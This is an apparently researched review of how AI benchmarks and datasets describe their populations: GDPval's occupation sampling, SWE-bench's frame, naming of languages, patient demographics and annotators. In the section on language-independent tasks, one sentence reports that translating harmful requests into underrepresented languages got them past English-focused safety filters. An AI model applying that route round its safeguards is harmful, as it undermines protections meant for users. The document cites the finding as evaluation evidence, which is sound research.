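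When a model writes the items, the sampling frame is whatever that model tends to write. FoFo, a test of whether models can follow formatting instructions, has 494 items generated with GPT-4 and then checked by hand. A human check removes bad items but does not add the kinds of format that GPT-4 left out, and there is no list of the formats people use at work to compare the items with. Bean and colleagues found that 47.5% of papers made some use of synthetic examples to enlarge a benchmark, and they warn that such examples may not represent the task space.

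Wang raises a related worry about scoring. From January to August 2026, a quarter of the papers both included model-generated material and used a language model to judge the answers. If the generator and the judge share blind spots, a larger benchmark will not reveal them. Most papers with this combination also used human or real-world material (77.3% over the whole period), so few benchmarks depend entirely on models. Wang's data can't show whether the same model generated the material and judged the answers.

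The number of papers that test models on professional subjects is growing quickly. Between the first eight months of 2024 and those of 2026, papers on finance or business rose from 102 to 667, and those on healthcare or biomedicine from 174 to 736. Software had the most papers of any professional field in 2026, with 1,128, compared with 219 on law or public policy and 149 on education. These counts reflect what researchers chose to test, and they can't be compared directly with employment statistics because they are grouped by subject, not occupation. Healthcare, for example, covers both hospital billing clerks and surgeons.

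### GDPval and occupational statistics

Some authors have started from employment statistics instead. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, aims to test models on "real-world economically valuable tasks" and uses US economic data to decide which tasks to include. The selection had four stages.

GDPval covers the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US gross domestic product in the second quarter of 2024. Within each sector, it selects the five occupations with the highest total wages among those whose work is mostly digital. The language model GPT-4o labeled each occupation's tasks, as listed in the US Department of Labor's O*NET database, as digital or not. GDPval weighted the tasks by relevance, importance and frequency, and an occupation qualified if digital tasks carried at least 60% of the total weight.

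The benchmark includes 44 occupations, one fewer than five from each of nine sectors would give. Workers in these occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. The team calculated total wages for 831 occupations, so the benchmark covers about 5% of them, though the ones it includes are among the largest by that measure.

Finally, the team recruited people from each occupation with at least four years of experience, and 14 on average, to write tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the product a professional would deliver, such as a spreadsheet or a legal document. The writers matched their requests to the O*NET tasks for their occupation so that the set would cover most of the listed work activities. Other professionals reviewed each task at least three times and rated how representative it was. The full set has 1,320 tasks,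 30 per occupation, and the public subset has 220, 5 per occupation.

A reader can reconstruct nearly all of how these tasks were chosen, which isn't true of most of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues coded. In their terms, the occupations were chosen by criterion sampling and the tasks within each occupation by targeted sampling. The selection of tasks is less certain, because there is no complete list of the work that, say, accountants did last year to draw from. The task writers' former employers include Apple, Goldman Sachs, Boeing and the US Department of Justice, so work for small firms may be scarce if the tasks reflect that experience.

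Patwardhan and colleagues call the breadth of their benchmark "representative". It is representative in the sense that it covers a range of occupations, but each has the same number of tasks regardless of how many people work in it. Professionals who compared the models' work with human work judged 47.6% of the deliverables from Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, to be as good as or better than the human version. That figure is an average over 44 equally weighted occupations, and it doesn't measure the share of these workers' time or pay that the model could replace.

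To estimate a share of pay, one would weight each occupation's result by its wages:

R = Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here rᵢ is the share of tasks in occupation i on which the model matched or beat the professional, and wᵢ is the occupation's total pay. If there were two occupations, with results of 60% and 30%, and total pay in the first were nine times that in the second, the equal-weight average would be 45% and the weighted average 57%. The team already has the wage data for this calculation because it used them to choose the occupations. Weighting would not correct problems with how tasks were chosen within each occupation, though, and five public tasks per occupation give only a very rough estimate of rᵢ.

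Patwardhan and colleagues checked their digital score against an established economic classification of tasks by David Autor and Daron Acemoglu. As expected, occupations scored as more digital involve more non-routine mental work and less routine and manual work. This is evidence that GPT-4o sorted the occupations sensibly, but it doesn't test whether the 30 tasks for an occupation resemble its typical working week. Matching tasks to O*NET activities shows which activities the benchmark includes, but not whether it includes them in the right proportions.

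The team acknowledges that the benchmark leaves out manual work and tasks that depend on unwritten know-how, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. Every task also comes with full instructions, whereas professionals often have to find out what the client wants. The models did worse in an experiment where the instructions gave less context.

The selection rule excludes more work than this list suggests. It drops every occupation that is less than 60% digital, including the digital tasks in it, and the benchmark cannot test the non-digital work in the occupations that remain. Sectors below 5% of GDP, lower-paid occupations and work outside the United States are also missing. The benchmark therefore represents something like "self-contained computer tasks with written instructions in 44 large US occupations", which is a much smaller population than "real-world economically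 valuable tasks".

### Freelance projects and code repositories

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in October 2025, contains 240 projects from professional freelancers. Its creators organised the projects by the job categories of Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work, and they span 23 of those categories, including design, architecture and video production. An agent has to deliver the finished product, and evaluators compare it with the freelancer's version.

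The named population, remote labour, is again larger than the frame. Clients hire freelancers for jobs they can describe in a brief and hand over, so this source has little of the work that salaried employees do from home, such as managing a budget over a year. The benchmark also excludes projects that need a team and those that need a conversation with the client, such as tutoring. Upwork's categories describe a market for projects, while O*NET describes occupations, so the results don't represent a share of jobs or wages. The frame is still closer than GDPval's to the question of whether an agent could take on a freelance commission.

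SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes its 2,294 tasks from 12 popular open-source Python projects. In each task, a model receives a real problem report and has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. To select the tasks, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues kept code changes that had resolved a reported problem and had come with new tests. They then ran the tests to confirm that they failed before the change and passed after it.

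SWE-bench does well on the second of the five reporting items because its selection rule is precise and repeatable. But its frame is limited to twelve mature public projects in one language, which contain no private company code, mobile apps or programs that a beginner is writing from scratch. The rule also excludes problems that nobody fixed and fixes that came without tests. Programmers spend much of their time on work that a set of solved problem reports can't include, such as deciding what to build.

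Within the sampling frame, each project's share of the tasks reflects how active the project is. Django and Flask are both toolkits for building websites, but Django supplies 850 tasks (37%) and Flask supplies 11. A model that solved 80% of the Django tasks and 50% of those from every other project would score 61%, or 52.5% if each project counted equally. Neither figure is the success rate for software problems in general, since no one has drawn a sample of those.

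| | GDPval | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 | 2,294 |
| Spread over | 44 occupations | 12 Python projects |
| Tasks in the largest group | 30 | 850 |
| Who wrote the tasks | Professionals, for the benchmark | Users and developers, in the course of their work |
| How the authors selected them | Economic data, then expert judgement | A fixed rule for code changes |

SWE-bench also has advantages over GDPval. Its tasks arose from real use, whereas GDPval's writers created theirs for a test and had to fit its format. With 850 Django tasks, SWE-bench can also give a fairly exact estimate of performance on Django, which GDPval cannot do for any occupation. SWE-bench is the better choice for a team that maintains a large Python project, but it is a poor basis for forecasts about jobs in software.

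Benchmarks built from SWE-bench's tasks inherit its sampling frame. SWT-Bench reuses SWE-bench's problem reports but asks models to write tests instead of fixes. In their published coding, the reviewers classified SWT-Bench as a complete real task, their highest grade for realism, and listed criterion sampling as its only method. Yet all of its problems are in Python and come from the same small group of projects. A benchmark can therefore score well on realism and on the quality of its selection rule while covering only a narrow range of tasks, so realism and representativeness need separate checks.

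*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) sets out eight guidelines, which include choosing suitable benchmarks and discussing a study's limitations and what was done about them. It cites a review of 72 papers on security and software engineering from 2023 and 2024, in which every paper had at least one pitfall specific to language models. The papers discussed only 15.7% of these pitfalls. A narrow sample of tasks is not the main pitfall, but the figure suggests that software researchers often leave readers to find a study's weaknesses.

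## Whether language technology papers name their languages and speakers

SWE-bench states that all its tasks are in Python, but many papers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software to handle text and speech, never mention which human language their data are in.

### The Bender rule

In 2011 the linguist Emily Bender asked authors to name the language they study, even when it is English. She argued that leaving it out gives the work a "false veneer of language-independence". The advice spread in 2019, when four researchers separately named it after her. Bender recounts this history in *High Resource Languages vs Low Resource Languages*, published in The Gradient.

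Papers that don't name their language usually use English data, because researchers treat English as the default. Researchers with Korean data expect to have to name the language, while those with English data may find it silly to do so, since the examples are in English and they assume readers know the standard datasets. Bender argues that the language is less obvious than it seems. For instance, "Penn Treebank" usually means a collection of English sentences with their grammar marked, but there are also Penn treebanks of Chinese and Arabic.

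The first reporting item is a named population, and the rule covers only a small part of it. An author who follows the rule narrows a claim about text to a claim about English text.

### Counts at LREC and ACL

*Do we Name the Languages we Study?* (Ducel, Fort and colleagues, 2022) draws on 13,931 articles from two conferences to measure how often authors follow the rule. The Language Resources and Evaluation Conference (LREC) focuses on datasets and tools, while the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) covers the whole field.

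One team member coded 970 randomly chosen articles by hand, 50 from each LREC and 10 from each year of ACL. An article passed if it named its language anywhere, even once at the end. If it didn't, the coder checked whether it used a resource that a public catalogue lists under a single language, which would let a reader deduce the language. The remaining articles either gave the reader no way to tell or, like some theoretical work, had no particular language to name.

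| | LREC, 2000–2020 | ACL, 1979–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles in the corpus | 6,669 | 7,262 |
| Articles coded by hand | 550 | 420 |
| Language named | 440 (80%) | 231 (55%) |
| Language not named but deducible | 20 (4%) | 42 (10%) |
| Neither, or rule not applicable | 90 (16%) | 147 (35%) |

The rule did not apply to 13% of the ACL articles, so 32% broke it, or 37% of those to which it applied. These counts fit both versions of the abstract of *Do we Name the Languages we Study?*, one of which says that 30% to 40% of ACL articles do not respect the rule and the other that only around half do. The LREC figure is less certain, because the paper's text gives 90% where the counts in its results give 80%, but LREC is well ahead of ACL either way. *Contrastive and diachronic study of unmentioned (by default ?) languages* (2022), by the same team, found slightly better practice at TALN, a French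 conference, than at ACL.

Three colleagues checked 73 of the articles, including some deliberately chosen difficult ones, and agreed with the first coder on about 77%. Ducel and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, but that can't be right for the same codes because kappa never exceeds raw agreement, so the 77% is the safer figure to use.

The team then trained a program on the hand-coded articles and ran it on the full corpus. It classified 59% of ACL articles as naming their language, close to the 55% found by hand. The share stayed between 50% and 60% in almost every year, with a rise in 2020 that may be partly due to Bender's essay.

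When authors did not name the language, every language the team could identify was English. The team could identify the language only in articles with a recognisable resource, though it would be surprising if the others were very different. The test was also easy to pass, since authors could write "Chinese" without saying which Chinese language they meant.

### Reviews since 2022

In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) examined nearly 300 publications on the safety of language models from ACL conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024. The rule was already well known when researchers wrote most of these papers. Of the papers they had collected, Yong and colleagues discarded 28% as off-topic. Among papers that studied only English, 50.6% never named it, while every paper on other languages named them. Yong and colleagues describe this partly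 as a failure to document limitations, but they coded only whether the name appears, so a paper that mentioned English once would pass even if it claimed that its results hold for all users.

The 50.6% is a share of English-only papers and the 32% from ACL is a share of all papers, so comparing them requires a common base. In *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?*, Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 7,906 recent NLP papers by the languages named in their titles and abstracts.

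| Languages studied | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 6,152 | 78% |
| One other language | 350 | 4% |
| Several, at least some of them named | 903 | 11% |
| Several, none named | 333 | 4% |
| No natural language involved | 168 | 2% |

If 78% of the older ACL articles were also English-only, the 32% would be about 41% of the English-only articles. Safety researchers therefore seem to have been no better than the field as a whole, and possibly worse, though the subjects and years differ too much for a firm comparison.

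Barkhordar and colleagues can't directly measure how many papers leave their language unnamed, because their scheme assigns papers that use well-known English benchmarks to English whether or not the abstract mentions English. But their table does show that 27% of the 1,236 papers on several languages gave only a number, such as "101 languages", or the word "multilingual". Some of these papers presumably list the languages in the body.

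Even careful readers can disagree about which languages a paper studied. Gagnier and Kirubakaran (2026), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation of Automated Language of Study Extraction*, each read the same 431 papers and produced identical lists of languages for 73.2% of them. Their agreement on whether a paper studied a given language (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.91 for Portuguese but 0.69 for English, which is consistent with authors mentioning English less clearly.

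### What naming a language costs the author

Barkhordar and colleagues mainly studied how reviewers react to a paper's choice of language. They defined a review as biased if the reviewer marked a paper down because of the language it studied, or praised the choice of language without engaging with the work. Whether a criticism is unfair depends on the scope of the paper's claims. Asking for tests on Japanese is reasonable if a paper claims its method works for all languages, but unfair if it limits its claims to Korean.

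NLP researchers labelled 529 passages from reviews using this definition, and the team then screened 15,645 reviews with the language model that best matched their labels. The model flagged bias in 14.8% of reviews of papers on a single language other than English and in 0.4% of reviews of English-only papers. Counting only negative comments, the rates were 10.5% and 0.35%. The rate for multilingual papers that named no languages was 0.3%, about the same as for English-only papers.

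Authors can therefore avoid a common complaint by staying vague. The low rate for vague papers may come partly from the method, because the model was given only the title, abstract and review, and could not recognise bias against a language named later in the paper. Most of the public reviews also concern accepted papers, so the true rate of bias could be higher. Still, authors who describe their population most precisely seem to attract the most criticism for it, and ACL Rolling Review's guidelines already warn reviewers against such criticism.

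### From language to speakers

Bender calls naming the language "the bare minimum". A reader who knew only that the data was in Portuguese would not know whether the hate-speech detector had learned the meaning of "bicha" used in Brazil or the one used in Portugal. In 2018 Bender and Batya Friedman proposed **data statements**, in which researchers also report the variety of the language, why they chose the texts, the demographics of speakers and annotators, and the speech situation (when, where, in what form and for whom people produced the language).

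For the detector, a short data statement might read: "Public posts in Brazilian, European, Angolan and Mozambican Portuguese, typed in 2025 for a general audience and not edited. We do not know the users' ages or first languages." Authors who lack demographic information can still report that it is missing. This matters particularly for Angola and Mozambique, where many people speak Portuguese as a second language.

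How often authors supply such details depends on what a reviewer counts. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues used a program that found some description of the speech context in 72.22% of the NeurIPS papers they assessed on that point, but a vague phrase was enough to qualify. Reporting looks much worse in a narrower field. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026) reviews 421 studies that apply NLP to students' comments on their teachers. Of these, 221 (52%) did not report the country, and the reviewers could establish the language of the comments in only 195, of which 89 were in English and 43 in Chinese. Depending on how many of the unresolved studies used English, its share of all 421 could be anywhere from 21% to 75%.

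Of the 284 studies where the number of institutions was clear, 232 drew on only one. Students at one university are a convenience sample, and if a paper doesn't name the country, readers can't guess which other students they resemble.

Research on culture has a similar gap. Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues surveyed more than 90 papers on culture in language models in 2024 and found that none explicitly defined culture. The papers used stand-ins, some for the group (such as a country, a language or a religion) and some for the content (such as food or values). Suppose a team tests a model on questions about Indian food and reports that it understands Indian culture. The team has named a country, but it has not established whether the questions cover both Kerala and Punjab, or whether their writers live in India or abroad. The country label only partly describes the population, and here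 it does not show which groups the model is most likely to fail.

### Measuring the variety of languages

Authors who test on several languages often call them "typologically diverse", meaning the languages differ in structure. *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?* (Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues, 2024) found 110 papers that made this claim. Many gave no justification, and four did not name their languages. The median paper used 11 languages. English appeared in 63 papers, German in 60 and Russian in 58, while no language from the Americas appeared in more than 10.

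They then measured how far apart the languages in each paper were, using a published measure of syntactic distance. On this scale, Danish is 0.22 from Norwegian, 0.59 from Spanish and 0.69 from Japanese. The average across papers was 0.64, and the lowest value was for a paper that based its claim on English, French and Spanish. Counting language families, a common justification, was a poor substitute for this measure. The average distance by family was 0.94, so papers that look very diverse by ancestry can contain languages with quite similar grammar.

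A distance between languages doesn't reveal which kinds are missing. For that, Samardžić, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Measure for Transparent Comparison of Linguistic Diversity*, compare a dataset with a reference sample of 100 languages, which the editors of the *World Atlas of Language Structures* chose to spread across families and regions. The method sorts both sets of languages into bins by some numerical feature, such as average word length, then scales up the smaller set so that the totals match. The score is

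J = Σ min(aⱼ, bⱼ) / Σ max(aⱼ, bⱼ)

where aⱼ and bⱼ are the numbers of languages in bin j for the dataset and the reference. It runs from 0, for no overlap, to 1, for identical distributions. Here is an invented dataset of ten languages.

| Average word length | Reference | Dataset | Dataset, scaled to 100 | Smaller value | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20 | 6 | 60 | 20 | 60 |
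| Medium | 50 | 4 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Long | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 10 | 100 | 60 | 140 |

The score is 60/140, or 0.43. Doubling the languages from ten to twenty in the same proportions would leave it unchanged. Replacing two of the short-word languages with two long-word ones would raise it to 0.67, and developers can tell from the empty bin which kind of language to add.

Word length works as a feature because languages that pack more grammar into each word tend to have longer words. Across 29 languages, it correlated at 0.69 with a score for the complexity of word forms, and a 500-word text is enough to estimate word length. Samardžić and colleagues applied their method to nine popular multilingual datasets and found that almost all lacked languages that build very long words from many meaningful parts. They also found only 97 distinct languages in the training data of one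 model whose developers had reported 104.

Ploeger and colleagues object that average word length can vary between kinds of text in the same language. Chinese characters also make words look shorter than they would in an alphabet. The alternative is to use grammatical features from databases, but these have gaps, and one standard tool fills in roughly 40% of its values from the closest related language.

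The index measures how well data reflect a reference that its editors chose for coverage. Each language counts once, however many people speak it. A developer who wants a system to serve most of the world's people has a different target population and would need to weight languages by their number of speakers, which would favour English and Mandarin. Either choice is defensible if the author states it.

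### Variety within one language

None of these scores measures variation among speakers of the same language, which is Nguyen and Ploeger's main concern. Dataset creators tend to favour standard varieties, and models trained mostly on those often do worse on dialects. Nguyen and Ploeger want researchers to measure dialect, style and the backgrounds of authors and annotators as well as vocabulary and meaning, and to choose the dimensions that matter for the task. They add a third component, **disparity**, to richness and evenness. Disparity is how different the categories are from one another, so three closely related dialects contribute less variety than three distant ones.

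They also want researchers to test the measures themselves. A measure of dialect diversity that recognises only the major dialects would miss the rest, even if researchers computed it carefully. For the Portuguese detector, a score that distinguished only Brazilian from European Portuguese would stay the same if every Angolan post disappeared. Popular scores based on text similarity have a related weakness, because they measure how alike the texts are, not what is missing.

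Nguyen and Ploeger accept that any number loses detail and that researchers may start to optimise a score at the expense of relevance. They argue for better measures but do not supply one. For most authors, a table of dialects and a sentence on who wrote the texts would be more useful than a new index.

### Tasks that seem independent of language

A small group of authors could correctly say that their work does not depend on the language. Ducel and colleagues judged the rule of naming the language inapplicable to 13% of their ACL articles, and Barkhordar and colleagues found no natural language in 2% of theirs. Barkhordar and colleagues used a stricter definition, and Ducel and colleagues gave every year since 1979 equal weight, so their sample contains many more old articles.

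The harder case is a method that runs on English text but contains no rules about English. Its developers may expect it to work in any language. Bender argued in 2009 that they can't tell this from English results, because they keep the versions that score best on English tests and may unintentionally adapt the method to English. English has spaces between words, few forms of each word and a fairly fixed word order, and many languages lack one or more of these. A program can also benefit from English in a task that seems independent of language. For example, a program that answers questions from a database has an easier job when the question and the column heading both contain the word "population", and it loses this advantage when the question is in Thai.

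Experiments also count against the reply. Ploeger and colleagues showed that a skewed choice of test languages can make a multilingual model look better than it is. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) cites several studies from 2024 in which translating a harmful request into an underrepresented language got it past safety filters designed mainly for English. The language changed the result, even though only the meaning of the request would seem to matter. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, but a safety paper that never mentions English gives readers no reason to check whether they have.

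The rule doesn't require authors to test more languages. Those who believe their method works for all languages can name the one they tested and present their claim about the others as a prediction.

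## Who the patients, participants and annotators are

A paper that names only the language of its data doesn't tell readers who the speakers are. Reviewers have found the same gap in how papers describe patients in medical scans, study participants, the annotators who label examples, and the groups that fairness researchers compare.

### Patients in medical images

Many standard medical imaging datasets were first released for competitions, in which teams run their algorithms on the same images. For *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025), 30 observers coded 249 competitions from 2018 to 2023, which contained 458 tasks. Two thirds of the competitions took place at MICCAI, the leading conference on computing for medical images.

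The organisers did not describe the study population for 41% of the tasks, and they gave no criteria for selecting cases for 49%. They reported the sex distribution for 30% of tasks. They gave a sufficiently detailed age distribution for only 5%, and partial information such as a mean age for another 26%. Lack of space in a paper can't explain these gaps, because the observers also searched competition websites and design documents.

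Rates are higher in some other parts of medicine. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* covers papers on eye disease in highly cited journals. *Gender and racial bias unveiled* covers 390 clinical AI studies worldwide, and *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* covers 171 studies of AI in clinical use. *Risk of Training Diagnostic Algorithms on Data with Demographic Bias* (2020) provides an older baseline from diagnosis papers at MICCAI 2018.

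| Material reviewed | Gave patients' sex | Gave race or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| 65 diagnosis papers, MICCAI 2018 | 18% (age or sex) | – |
| 458 competition tasks, 2018–2023 | 30% | – |
| Eye disease papers, 2020–2023 | 58.6% | 35.8% |
| 390 clinical AI studies | 69% | 15% |
| 171 studies of AI in clinical use | 49% | – |

The rows differ in subject and method, so they show a range rather than a trend. Of the 12 MICCAI papers that gave age or sex, ten were about brain imaging and only three considered their results in light of that information.

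Authors report patients' location far more often than their sex. Of the 171 studies of AI in clinical use, 164 reported location and 83 reported sex. Competition organisers stated where the training data came from for 85% of tasks. The median competition task used images from a single centre, and 70% of tasks included data from the US, while 1% included data from Africa.

Coverage is uneven within the United States too. Kaushal and colleagues found in 2020 that 71% of the US clinical studies they reviewed used patients from at least one of three states, California, Massachusetts and New York, and that 34 states supplied no patients. *Validation of a Deep Learning Tool in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* gives the total as 56 studies, so the 71% is 40 of them. Its own brain haemorrhage scans came from 44 states and 204 cities, which is much wider coverage, but a count of states does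 not show whether the patients resemble Americans with brain haemorrhages in age or race.

The competitions also use a different mix of scans from the one doctors order. Reinke and colleagues compared them with 2016 imaging rates for older Americans, who had 139 MRI, 428 CT and 495 ultrasound scans per 1,000 person-years. MRI made up 13% of these scans, but its share in the competitions was 4.4 times as high, at about 58%. The team suggests that there were many brain tasks because large collections of brain scans were openly available. If so, the competitions are partly a convenience sample of medical imaging.

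Reporting doesn't seem to be improving. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) compares surgical papers from MICCAI 2023 and MICCAI 2025. The share that ignored fairness or bias rose from 89% to 94%, and the share that did not fully report dataset sizes rose from 59% to 66%. These increases are small enough to be due to chance.

Missing demographic data also prevents others from checking how well a collection represents its population. Dulaney and Virostko (2024), in *Disparities in the Demographic Composition of The Cancer Imaging Archive*, compared a large public archive with US cancer patients, but they could use only the 83 of its 189 studies that were human cancer studies with demographic data. Researchers who reviewed 181 public datasets for children's scans had the same difficulty. They found that children made up less than 1% of patients, but they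 could calculate this only for datasets with sufficient information on age, according to Becker's Hospital Review in *Lack of pediatric imaging data limits AI innovation*.

### What STANDING Together asks for

*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents the 29 STANDING Together recommendations for this kind of reporting, 18 for people who create health datasets and 11 for people who use them. An international group of patients, clinicians, data scientists and regulators wrote them. The group put candidate recommendations to 194 people from 25 countries in repeated rounds of voting, then settled the final wording at a meeting.

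Dataset creators should describe where the data originated, how they sampled them and how the sampling may have affected the composition. Three recommendations deal directly with the people in the data:

- Summarise the groups present, explain the choice of categories, and point out any groups known to be missing, with the reason.
- Explain how each characteristic was recorded and whether anyone later merged or changed the categories. Give the share of people listed as "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say".
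- Supply relevant characteristics for each individual, or totals if individual data could identify or endanger someone. If the information is missing, say why.

The creator of a chest X-ray dataset might write, "Sex comes from hospital registration forms and is unknown for 3% of patients. The hospital does not treat children, so the data include none." Those sentences would cover composition and limits. The three recommendations do not include a comparison with outside figures like the one Dulaney and Virostko made, but identifying missing groups requires some idea of who should be in the data.

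The recommendations are not binding unless a journal, funder or regulator adopts them. Alderman and colleagues accept that a team may be unable to meet them all, and ask it to document and explain what is missing.

### Participants in fairness papers

*WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) examined the 416 papers published from 2018 to 2022 at FAccT, the main conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Researchers who study fairness in AI might be expected to pay the most attention to whom their data represent. "WEIRD" is a term from psychology for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

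The study covered 128 papers for which the number of people in the data and their countries could be established. In 108 of these (84%), everyone came from Western countries. Nine papers had only non-Western participants and 11 had both. In 63% of the 128, everyone came from the United States. "Western" follows Samuel Huntington's classification of civilisations, which places Japan and South Korea outside the West.

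The 84% applies only to papers with an identifiable country. Another 98 papers used data but did not qualify, either because the data did not concern people or because the country or number of participants was unclear. If all 98 had included people from outside the West, the exclusively Western share would fall to 48%. That is an extreme case, but the papers don't give enough information to calculate the true share.

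Septiandri and colleagues emailed 42 dataset owners for missing information and received 19 replies. They still could not establish the country for 9 of those datasets, so they learned it for at most 10.

Papers from CHI, the leading conference on how people interact with computers, give a better measure of how often authors report participants' countries. Linxen and colleagues, whose method the FAccT review copied, found 2,768 CHI papers from 2016 to 2020 that studied people. Only 1,076 (39%) gave information on the participants' countries.

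Of the 128 FAccT papers, 90 relied entirely on existing datasets. Septiandri and colleagues counted the people in a dataset each time a paper used it, to show the effect of reuse. Germany's total of 15,750 participants therefore includes the 1,000 loan applicants in the German Credit dataset 13 times. A reader unaware of the repeated counting could mistake the total for a sizeable German sample.

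An American sample suits a claim about Americans, and some of these papers study particular groups in the United States, such as Black or Native American people. The review records where the people in the data lived, but it does not establish how many authors made claims about people elsewhere.

### Who labelled the data

A label records the judgement of the annotator who assigned it. Annotators from Lisbon and São Paulo, for example, could reasonably disagree about whether a Portuguese post containing "bicha" is hateful. A reader needs to know who the annotators were to know whose judgement the model learned.

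Geiger, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Garbage In, Garbage Out?*, reviewed 164 papers, most of them about training programs to classify tweets. Of the 74 papers that collected new labels from people, 18 (24%) gave no information about who the annotators were. This was a lenient test, because the reviewers counted a phrase such as "we labelled" as a statement that the authors had done the work themselves.

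The papers gave fewer details about the annotation process. Of the 74 papers, 41 gave the number of annotators and 11 described any annotator training. Eleven papers used paid online workers, and none of these reported the workers' pay. In 37 papers, several people labelled the same items, and 26 of these papers reported how closely the annotators agreed.

Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021) extended the review to other sciences in *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*. They drew 200 papers at random from 25,883 published between 2013 and 2018. Of the 45 whose authors had collected their own labels, 19 (42%) did not identify the annotators.

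| | Papers on tweets | Papers across the sciences |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with new human labels | 74 | 45 |
| No information on who labelled | 18 (24%) | 19 (42%) |
| 95% interval (Wilson) | 16% to 35% | 29% to 57% |
| Some details of annotators' training | 11 (15%) | 7 (16%) |
| Several annotators for at least some items | 37 (50%) | 6 (13%) |

The difference between 24% and 42% is borderline statistically significant. The difference in the last row is much larger, although some studies may have used several annotators without reporting it. The reviewers often missed details at first. In the second study, the reviewers who answered a question all agreed in only 48% of cases on average, so the team settled disagreements by discussion and then rechecked the papers.

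Both teams used broad categories such as "paper's authors" and "experts". A paper could meet their criteria without giving the annotators' country, age or first language, all of which would matter when labelling hate speech. The share of papers that describe their annotators as a population must therefore be lower than these results suggest.

The most recent comparable evidence is from medical imaging, where annotators' qualifications matter most. Reinke and colleagues found that the annotators' expertise was unclear or missing for 27% of competition tasks. Organisers fully documented the labelling instructions for only 40% of tasks, and did not report agreement between annotators for 74%. Among surgical papers at MICCAI 2025, 95% did not report this agreement. Geiger, Cope and colleagues cite an error rate of about 3% to 5% among practising radiologists, so even experts' labels need to be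 checked for agreement.

### Groups missing from fairness research

Authors can also change the population after they obtain the data. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) examines 280 uses of 36 datasets of people across 142 papers. It focuses on protected attributes, which are characteristics such as sex, race or religion that are covered by anti-discrimination laws.

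None of the 36 datasets recorded religion, belief or political opinion. Only three recorded disability or health conditions, and no paper used that information to test for fairness. More recorded wealth or social class, but researchers often used this information to make predictions rather than to check whether a model was fair to poor people.

Other groups disappeared during data preparation. Simson and colleagues examined 69 papers that used COMPAS, a dataset of risk scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, with six racial categories: African-American, Asian, Caucasian, Hispanic, Native American and Other. In 59 of the papers, the reviewers could work out what the authors had done with these categories.

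| Treatment of the racial categories | Papers |
|---|---|
| Kept all six | 1 |
| Merged some of them | 20 |
| Removed some people from the data | 38 |

In 53 of the 59 papers, authors used only two racial groups, most often by keeping only African-American and Caucasian defendants. A paper that does this can support a claim about the gap between those two groups in one county, but it provides no evidence about Hispanic defendants. Only the paper that kept every defendant had separate groups for Asian and Native American defendants. Few authors described how they handled the racial categories, and fewer justified it.

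Simson and colleagues suspect that authors chose two groups partly because many fairness methods are easier to apply to two. An error rate measured on a handful of people is also very uncertain, which is a reason to avoid conclusions about a small group, but authors can still say how many people they removed.

In half of 262 prediction experiments, the reviewers either could not tell which features the model used or had to guess. The protected attribute was unclear in 9%. The reviewers tested whether such details matter on a dataset of telephone marketing calls by a Portuguese bank, which nine papers had prepared in seven different ways. Some authors compared customers by age, for instance, and others by job or marital status. Those who used age divided customers into two age groups in three different ways.

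The team trained 13 models on each of the seven versions and ranked them by accuracy and by fairness, measured as the difference in error rates between groups. The accuracy rankings were similar across versions, with an average rank correlation of 0.75. For fairness the correlation was 0.04, so the fairest model in one version could be among the least fair in another. Calling a model fair "on the Bank dataset" therefore means little without a description of the groups.

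The papers in the main review date from 2021 or earlier. Simson and colleagues also checked some papers from 2023 and found largely the same practices, except that researchers had quickly adopted a newer collection of US census data.

### Do the reasons for silence hold?

Incomplete reporting on patients and participants often goes unexplained. According to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news outlet, a study of dementia AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration found incomplete reporting on disease status, age, sex, race and ethnicity for 23 devices. It found no justification for any of them. More than 90% of the eye disease papers did not discuss the limits of their reporting on sex. The usual reasons given for incomplete reporting are privacy, the law and unreliable categories.

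Privacy justifies withholding individual records more often than it justifies withholding totals. A statement that 416 of 800 patients were women identifies nobody. Totals can identify someone when a group is tiny, such as a single patient over 90 from a small ethnic minority in a named town, but authors can use broader age bands. Some characteristics need more protection. Alderman and colleagues point out that information about sexual orientation could lead to imprisonment or execution in some countries.

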